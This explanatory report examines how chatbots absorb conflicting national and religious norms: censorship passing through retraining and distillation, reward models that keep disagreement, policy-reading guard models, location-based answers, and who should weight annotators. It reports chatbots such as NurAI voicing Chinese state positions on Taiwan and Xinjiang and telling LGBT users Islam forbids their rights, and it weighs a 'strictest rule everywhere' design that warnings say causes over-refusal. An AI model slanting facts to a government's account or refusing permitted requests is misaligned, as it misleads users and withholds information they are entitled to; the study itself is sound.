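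Retraining can also affect only a limited range of questions. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek's V3, gave a balanced English answer about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the testers mistakenly typed "it's own country", its answer was that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. DeepSeek's original training evidently still affected some of the chatbot's answers.

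The alternative is distillation, in which a different model learns from a Chinese model's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a later experiment by the American company CTGT found no such transfer.

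CTGT trained OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It then tested both models with 152 pairs of questions, each matching a sensitive Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere. One pair matched the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign that led to a famine, with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four other models scored the answers from 0 to 100. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, posted by CTGT's founder as cgorlla, reports that DeepSeek's scores for the two kinds of subject differed by 45 points on the core political pairs. The models trained on DeepSeek's answers stayed within one point of the original gpt-oss.

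However, the training examples were about finance and contained nothing politically sensitive about China. The experiment shows only that censorship did not transfer through unrelated answers. A dataset that included DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen could teach the Chinese government's account directly, which the experiment did not test.

Earlier research found that a model can pass on hidden traits through unrelated data when teacher and student start from the same weights. DeepSeek and gpt-oss did not. cgorlla acknowledges that a Chinese student model might therefore behave differently, and CTGT plans to test one. For now, a developer who merges datasets has more reason to worry about Chinese models' answers on history and politics than about those on accounting.

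### Sexuality and religion

The large audits are almost entirely about politics. Their questions on religion are mostly about the Chinese government's treatment of believers. There is little evidence of how models trained in different countries would handle a joke about a prophet or explicit fiction.

The China Media Project's tests show why models need separate questions about religion. Qwen2.5 could discuss the Tiananmen killings in several languages, but it followed the Chinese Communist Party's position on religious freedom in Tibet. A developer who asked only about Tiananmen might conclude that the model had no official slant. Colville and colleagues ran no controlled comparison, so the model's answers about Tibet could come from pretraining, preference data or deliberate fine-tuning.

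NurAI is a rare example of two sets of norms in one chatbot. Its Malaysian developer, Zetrix, started with DeepSeek's weights, worked with DeepSeek's engineers and used material from Islamic scholars across Southeast Asia. When asked in English about Malaysia's and Indonesia's positions on LGBT rights, the chatbot emphasised the community's suffering. In Malay and Indonesian, it urged gay people to "turn towards Allah" and reform. When a user asked how to protect their own rights as an LGBT person, it said in English and Malay that Islam did not permit this.

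The 16-year-old who wants advice on coming out would therefore probably get a religious objection from NurAI. That objection is much more likely to come from Zetrix's own training than from Chinese rules, because Chinese regulators have no reason to invoke Islam.

The same chatbot repeated the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang, although Malaysians have protested in support of the Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim. That answer probably came from DeepSeek's training, and Zetrix either did not try to change it or tried and failed. On each subject, the chatbot seems to have followed the source that covered it most thoroughly.

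When asked in Malay about supporting Taiwan's democracy, NurAI answered that this would conflict with an Islamic perspective that recognises the One-China principle. Neither Islamic law nor China's labelling standard contains such a rule. The answer combined the two sources by using Islamic authority to justify a Chinese political position.

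## Ways to keep the disagreement visible, and who sets the weights

Probably nobody at Zetrix chose NurAI's answer about Taiwan, which mixed two sources that training had made indistinguishable. Developers can keep sources distinguishable at several stages, from the dataset to the finished product, but someone still has to make a choice with each method.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What someone still has to choose |
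|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Labels, with the law, guideline and annotators behind each | A dataset that developers can sort or weight by source | Which sources to use, and for what |
| Reward model with a spread of scores | Ratings or comparisons from people who disagree | A range of scores for each answer | Whether to follow the average or avoid answers that some people hate |
| Reward model for one country | Preferences of people in that country | One score per answer for that country | Who speaks for the country, and which users get its model |
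| Guard model that reads a policy | A written policy and a conversation | A verdict under that policy | Who writes the policy |
| Behaviour by place of use | The user's location and the local rules | Different answers in different places | Which local rules to obey |

### Recording where a label came from

A full record for each label would give the law or policy behind it, the date of the guideline, the annotator's country, and whether the annotator was applying a rule or giving an opinion. China's GB/T 45652 already requires the names of the dataset and organisation, but this is only part of the information needed. The record should also define each category, because datasets use different ones.

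Developers have to collect this information at the start because they can't reconstruct it later. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many combinations of groups can produce the same voting shares. Suppose annotators compare a refusal, a short account and a full account of the Tiananmen killings, and every pair splits 50–50. Half might rank the refusal first, the short account second and the full account last, and the other half the reverse. The short account is then everyone's second choice and the natural compromise. But the votes would be the same if half ranked the short account first, the refusal second and the full account last, and the other half the reverse, which would make the refusal everyone's second choice.

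Even an annotator's country is hard to record accurately. Saakyan and colleagues recommend asking annotators where they were born or have lived longest. Current residence may reflect a recent move, and people with several nationalities may report whichever one earns them the most on crowdwork sites.

Detailed records also make annotators easier to identify, as Saakyan and colleagues warn. Identification would be a serious danger for someone in China who labeled an accurate account of Tiananmen as harmless. Readers may also use the data to stereotype individuals by their group's average. A developer can reduce both risks by publishing the guideline and country with each label and keeping age, religion and other personal details private.

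### Reward models that keep a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting an average and a spread for each answer instead of a single score, which can't distinguish indifference from deep disagreement.

Pairwise choices alone can't fully show how much people disagree about an answer. In a model that gives each answer an average score and a spread, the chance that one answer beats another depends on the gap between their averages divided by their combined spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the choices can't determine the size of either.

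The proposed solution is to ask two more questions about each answer, whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people place an answer above the low bar and 16% place it above the high bar, its average is 0 and its spread (standard deviation) is about 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the average is still 0 but the spread is about 4.

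Preference datasets rarely include these extra labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other reward models and with language models used as judges. A developer who did the same for accounts of Tiananmen would be measuring human disagreement partly through another model's harm ratings. The method also assumes that opinions form a single bell curve, so it would represent two opposed camps as a cluster around a middle position that nobody holds.

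*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption. A language model reads the prompt and answer, and a small network turns random noise into a score. Repeating the process 32 times gives 32 scores, which can cluster around several values. This model averaged 66.2 across five benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for a single-score model with the same training data and underlying language model, so keeping the spread need not reduce accuracy.

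The method takes more computation because it works better when the model scores each answer many times. On RewardBench 2, accuracy was 56.5% with one score per answer and 65.6% with 32. The spread of the scores is also an unreliable sign of disagreement between people. The model produced separate clusters of scores for 63.2% of the answers that people had rated both low and high for helpfulness, but also for 37.6% of those on which people nearly agreed.

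Someone still has to turn the scores into a decision. Suppose half the raters give a full account of Tiananmen a score of 2 and half give it −2, while everyone gives a vague answer −0.3. The full account has the higher average, 0. Wang and colleagues also test a cautious score, which subtracts 0.4 times the spread from the average. The full account then scores −0.8, below the vague answer, which stays at −0.3. A developer who chose the cautious score to reduce risk would also favour whoever objects most strongly.

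The data may contain little disagreement about harm. In one dataset that Wang and colleagues analysed, annotators agreed completely about harmlessness on 87.11% of examples, but made opposite judgments about which answer was better overall on 45.64%. If all the annotators follow one guideline, a model can't learn from them how another country's guideline differs. And like Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, a spread can show that people disagree without showing who disagrees.

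Halpern and colleagues train a small set of reward models instead of one. If 60% of annotators prefer a refusal, models carrying about 60% of the total weight should rank the refusal higher. The developer can then show users several answers or a consensus version, let each user choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights. Random selection suits short stories better than legal duties. If users choose, someone who wants an essay denying the Holocaust can pick the model most likely to write it.

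Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove models that disagree with the population unusually often and lose little accuracy. This could screen out extreme views, but it might also remove a model that represented a small country's rules.

### Reward models for one country

If a developer knows where the annotators live, it can train a separate reward model for each country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven countries using the PRISM dataset. The method starts with a general reward model as a stand-in for mainstream preferences. It drops most of a country's comparisons on which the general model already agrees, because those add little, and gives the rest less weight the more strongly the general model disagrees. A comparison gets 37% of full weight if the general model scores the country's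 rejected answer one point above the country's preferred one, and 5% if the gap is three points.

The table shows how often three versions picked the answer that people in the country preferred. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Country | General model | Trained on all the country's comparisons | Oh and colleagues' method, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
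| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |

Most of the improvement comes simply from using the country's data. With a larger starting model, Tülu 3, the general version averaged 62.6% and the best country-specific version reached only 63.0%.

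The samples are small. Oh and colleagues included countries with more than 20 respondents and set aside 15% of respondents for testing, so a country with 21 respondents would have about three in its test set. All the data is in English, and none of the seven countries is China or an EU member.

Oh and colleagues present reducing the weight of strong disagreements as a safeguard against biased or harmful preferences, which makes sense if the disagreements are mistakes or extreme views. But these are also the comparisons over which jurisdictions conflict most. If the general model strongly favoured an accurate account of Tiananmen, a preference for a refusal in the Chinese data would have almost no effect, while a preference for a more formal tone would count nearly in full. The resulting model would follow local preferences on style but keep the general model's idea of harm.

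*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained separate language models for the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. An Alibaba model first wrote a reason for each choice, based on the annotator's demographic details and theories of personality, culture and morality. On average, the trained models matched survey answers and cultural norms 8.59% better, in relative terms, than the best alternative. Another model, which other researchers had trained directly on cultural surveys, scored below a model without that training for the United States, India and Brazil, so adding a country's data can make a model represent that country worse.

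Dey and colleagues describe the reasons as plausible explanations, not facts about what the annotators thought. The model may therefore receive a French woman's preference along with a Chinese company's guess about why French women think as they do. Both teams acknowledge that treating a country as one unit hides the differences within it. The offensiveness studies found those differences to be much larger than the differences between countries.

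### Guard models that read the rules

Some newer guard models take the rules as part of their input. A developer could give the same guard China's 31 risks for one service and OpenAI's rules for another, and update either by editing the text. Two conflicting policies can then coexist without anyone averaging them.

The main drawback is unreliability. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested guards with several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and because reading policies is slow, the company uses faster models to decide which content to check. So a guard of this kind doesn't remove the need for labelled data.

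Legal rules are especially difficult for models to apply because they contain exceptions and conditions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,000 policies written for 1,000 conversations, asking them to name every rule that a conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions, and to 12.9% when the policies also used invented concepts. Latvia's law on Holocaust denial resembles the policies with exceptions or conditions, because it covers Nazi crimes only if they targeted the Latvian state. The models may have reached the right overall verdict more often, since naming every broken rule is harder than deciding whether a text breaks any.

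Guards trained for this task may do better. The largest model in *AdaGuard* (2026) named the complete set of rules in 77.10% of examples, though on a different test. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's guard slightly outperformed its closest rival on custom policies, but its F1 on standard text tests was 0.03 to 0.04 lower than Qwen3Guard's.

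A guard may also follow habits from its training instead of the supplied policy. *LPG* (2026) reports that removing the policy lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points, so the guards were using it. But when the researchers shuffled the order of the rules, one small Qwen model's verdicts were only about 80% consistent. Having the model reason before answering raised consistency to 89%.

Whoever supplies the policy decides what the guard blocks. The same guard could enforce the Xinjiang regulation on beards and face-covering robes as readily as a ban on incitement. A customer could also write a permissive policy to avoid its supplier's rules, unless the supplier adds some that the customer can't remove. A guard can block an account of Tiananmen, but it can't produce one that the chatbot never learned to write. It also can't make a chatbot pass China's 90% test, which applies before filtering.

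### Different answers in different places

A company can instead vary the chatbot's behaviour by country. Kolt and colleagues suggest doing this with real-time location data, information about the user, and regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law. The chatbot can then obey conflicting laws without combining them.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, says localisation may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". Some limits apply everywhere, including OpenAI's refusal to let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance.

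OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes an exception for legal compliance, which can override principles that other kinds of localisation can't. If a country banned accurate accounts of a massacre, OpenAI could leave the facts out, as long as it flagged the omission. That would change the substance of the answer, but a user who knows about the omission can look elsewhere. Some governments might also object to the notice.

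Location is also easy to fake. With a virtual private network (VPN), a user in Berlin who wants an essay denying the Holocaust can appear to be in Chicago, and a user in Shanghai who wants the truth about Tiananmen can appear to be in Singapore if the service is reachable. The software can't block the first request and allow the second without evaluating their content.

### Five positions on the weights

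Recording who disagrees doesn't settle whose judgment should count.

**Equal weight for each population.** This position holds that people affected by a chatbot should have a say in it, even if their country has no AI company and has published no datasets. It prevents a group from prevailing just because it has the most labels. But it is hard to decide what to count equally. If China, the United States and the EU each count once, each has a third of the weight. If each person counts once, China has about 64%, the EU about 20% and the United States about 15%.

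Developers also need reliable evidence of what each population thinks. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticises an earlier method that trained a model to represent each community and weighted the models by population share. The method assumed that each model represented its community well, which is hard to test.

**The law of the place of use.** Kolt and colleagues argue that law can have a public legitimacy that a company's policy lacks, because in a democracy it comes from accountable institutions and people can challenge or change it. Following local law stops a company in California from overruling the Polish parliament. But the argument is much weaker where citizens cannot remove the government or openly oppose its laws, and a state could use the law to hide its own crimes. Kolt and colleagues treat law as a minimum that other standards can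 add to, and an annotator often can't use it to decide which of two lawful answers is better.

One option is to apply **the strictest rule everywhere**. A user who is refused an answer can usually look elsewhere, while the victim of a harmful answer may never have used the chatbot. This option also needs no location checks, which users could evade with a VPN. Saakyan and colleagues found that about a tenth of the items they studied might be unsafe to only one cultural group, which a majority vote would miss. Yet they warn that always siding with the group that says "unsafe" may cause over-refusal or censorship, and suggest adapting models to where they are used. If the strictest rule always won, any government could restrict what the chatbot tells people in every other country by banning it at home.

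A developer could treat the human rights standards in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as a minimum and leave everything else to local rules. Governments with very different traditions negotiated the covenant, so no single company or country wrote it. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information across borders, and allows restrictions only if they are set by law and necessary for certain purposes. Article 20 requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

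However, the covenant binds states rather than developers, and its words need interpretation. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, and the United States ratified it with a reservation to Article 20. In practice, the developer would have to decide what the floor requires of a chatbot.

The developer can set the weights according to **its own published principles**. Someone at the company has to make the final decision anyway, and publishing the principles lets outsiders compare them with the model's behaviour. Users everywhere get the same treatment and can switch to a competitor. The principles need not come from a company, since public universities wrote the charter for Apertus.

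OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends giving users wide freedom by arguing that the company would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But the company's ban on hateful content is also a moral judgment, and so is its decision about which rules users may change. Publishing a rule doesn't give people any power over it, and switching to a competitor helps only if its rules are different.

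### Tiananmen and Holocaust denial

The positions lead to different answers when one user asks for an accurate account of the Tiananmen killings and another asks for an essay denying the Holocaust.

| Position | Accurate account of Tiananmen | Essay denying the Holocaust |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each jurisdiction | Allowed, by two to one | Probably refused |
| Equal weight for each person | Probably refused, if labels made under China's standard count as Chinese opinion | Probably refused |
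| Law of the place of use | Very likely withheld in China, allowed in the United States and the EU | Allowed in the United States, but publishing it is a crime in much of the EU |
| Strictest rule everywhere | Refused everywhere | Refused everywhere |
| Human rights floor | Allowed everywhere | Developers could defend either choice |
| Developer's published principles | Allowed under OpenAI's, with a notice if local law requires omissions | Depends on whether the developer counts denial as hateful |

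The human rights floor clearly protects the account, because hiding a government's killing of its own citizens is not a legitimate reason to restrict information. Whether it protects denial is less clear. In 1996 the UN Human Rights Committee upheld France's conviction of the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson, partly because his statements could strengthen antisemitism. In 2011 the same committee wrote that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the covenant. A developer who adopted the floor would still need a separate rule for the essay, and might have to stay out of China to keep providing the account.

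Many people would want the chatbot to give the account everywhere and refuse to write the essay. Weighting the jurisdictions equally produces that result, but only because two of these three allow the account. Adding two jurisdictions whose governments censor the subject would make the chatbot refuse to give the account.

A better reason to treat the requests differently is that the evidence supports the account and refutes the essay. Evidence doesn't depend on how many annotators accept it, so a developer can settle the factual question before weighting anyone's preferences. This would keep an accurate account out of a "misinformation" category no matter how many annotators labeled it that way. Deciding whether a chatbot may write something false on request would still require a judgment about harm, since novels and debating exercises often contain falsehoods.

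### Labels that annotators had to give

If every person gets equal weight, the result depends on whether a label required by the Chinese state should count as a Chinese person's opinion. It shouldn't, because a required label reveals almost nothing about the annotator's own view. The state has also kept the evidence from many of the people whose opinion the label would represent. Weighting such labels by population would give the government's position the weight of 1.4 billion people's opinions.

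Under the law-of-place position, the same label keeps its full standing, because only the rule matters there.

A Chinese developer could fairly reply that Western users never chose OpenAI's or Anthropic's policies either. The lack of public input that Kolt and colleagues criticise supports this reply. Labels made under OpenAI's rules are no better evidence of American opinion than required labels are of Chinese opinion.

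OpenAI's policy and China's GB/T 45654 differ in what people can do about them. Americans can criticise OpenAI's policy in public, use a rival or ask Congress to intervene. China invited public comments on a draft of its standard in 2024, but nobody there could safely have used that to demand an accurate account of Tiananmen. This gives company rules a better claim to be tolerated, but not to represent anyone who had no part in writing them.

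State involvement alone is a poor reason to discount a label. Germany's ban on Holocaust denial carries the threat of prison, but an elected parliament passed it, courts can review it and citizens can campaign for its repeal. Hungary's parliament also passed its restrictions on portraying homosexuality, which ended after voters had replaced the government that backed them and a court ruled against them.

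A developer can keep required labels as a record of the rules without counting them as votes when it averages preferences. It then has to justify obeying any particular rule, because that decision is no longer hidden in the average.
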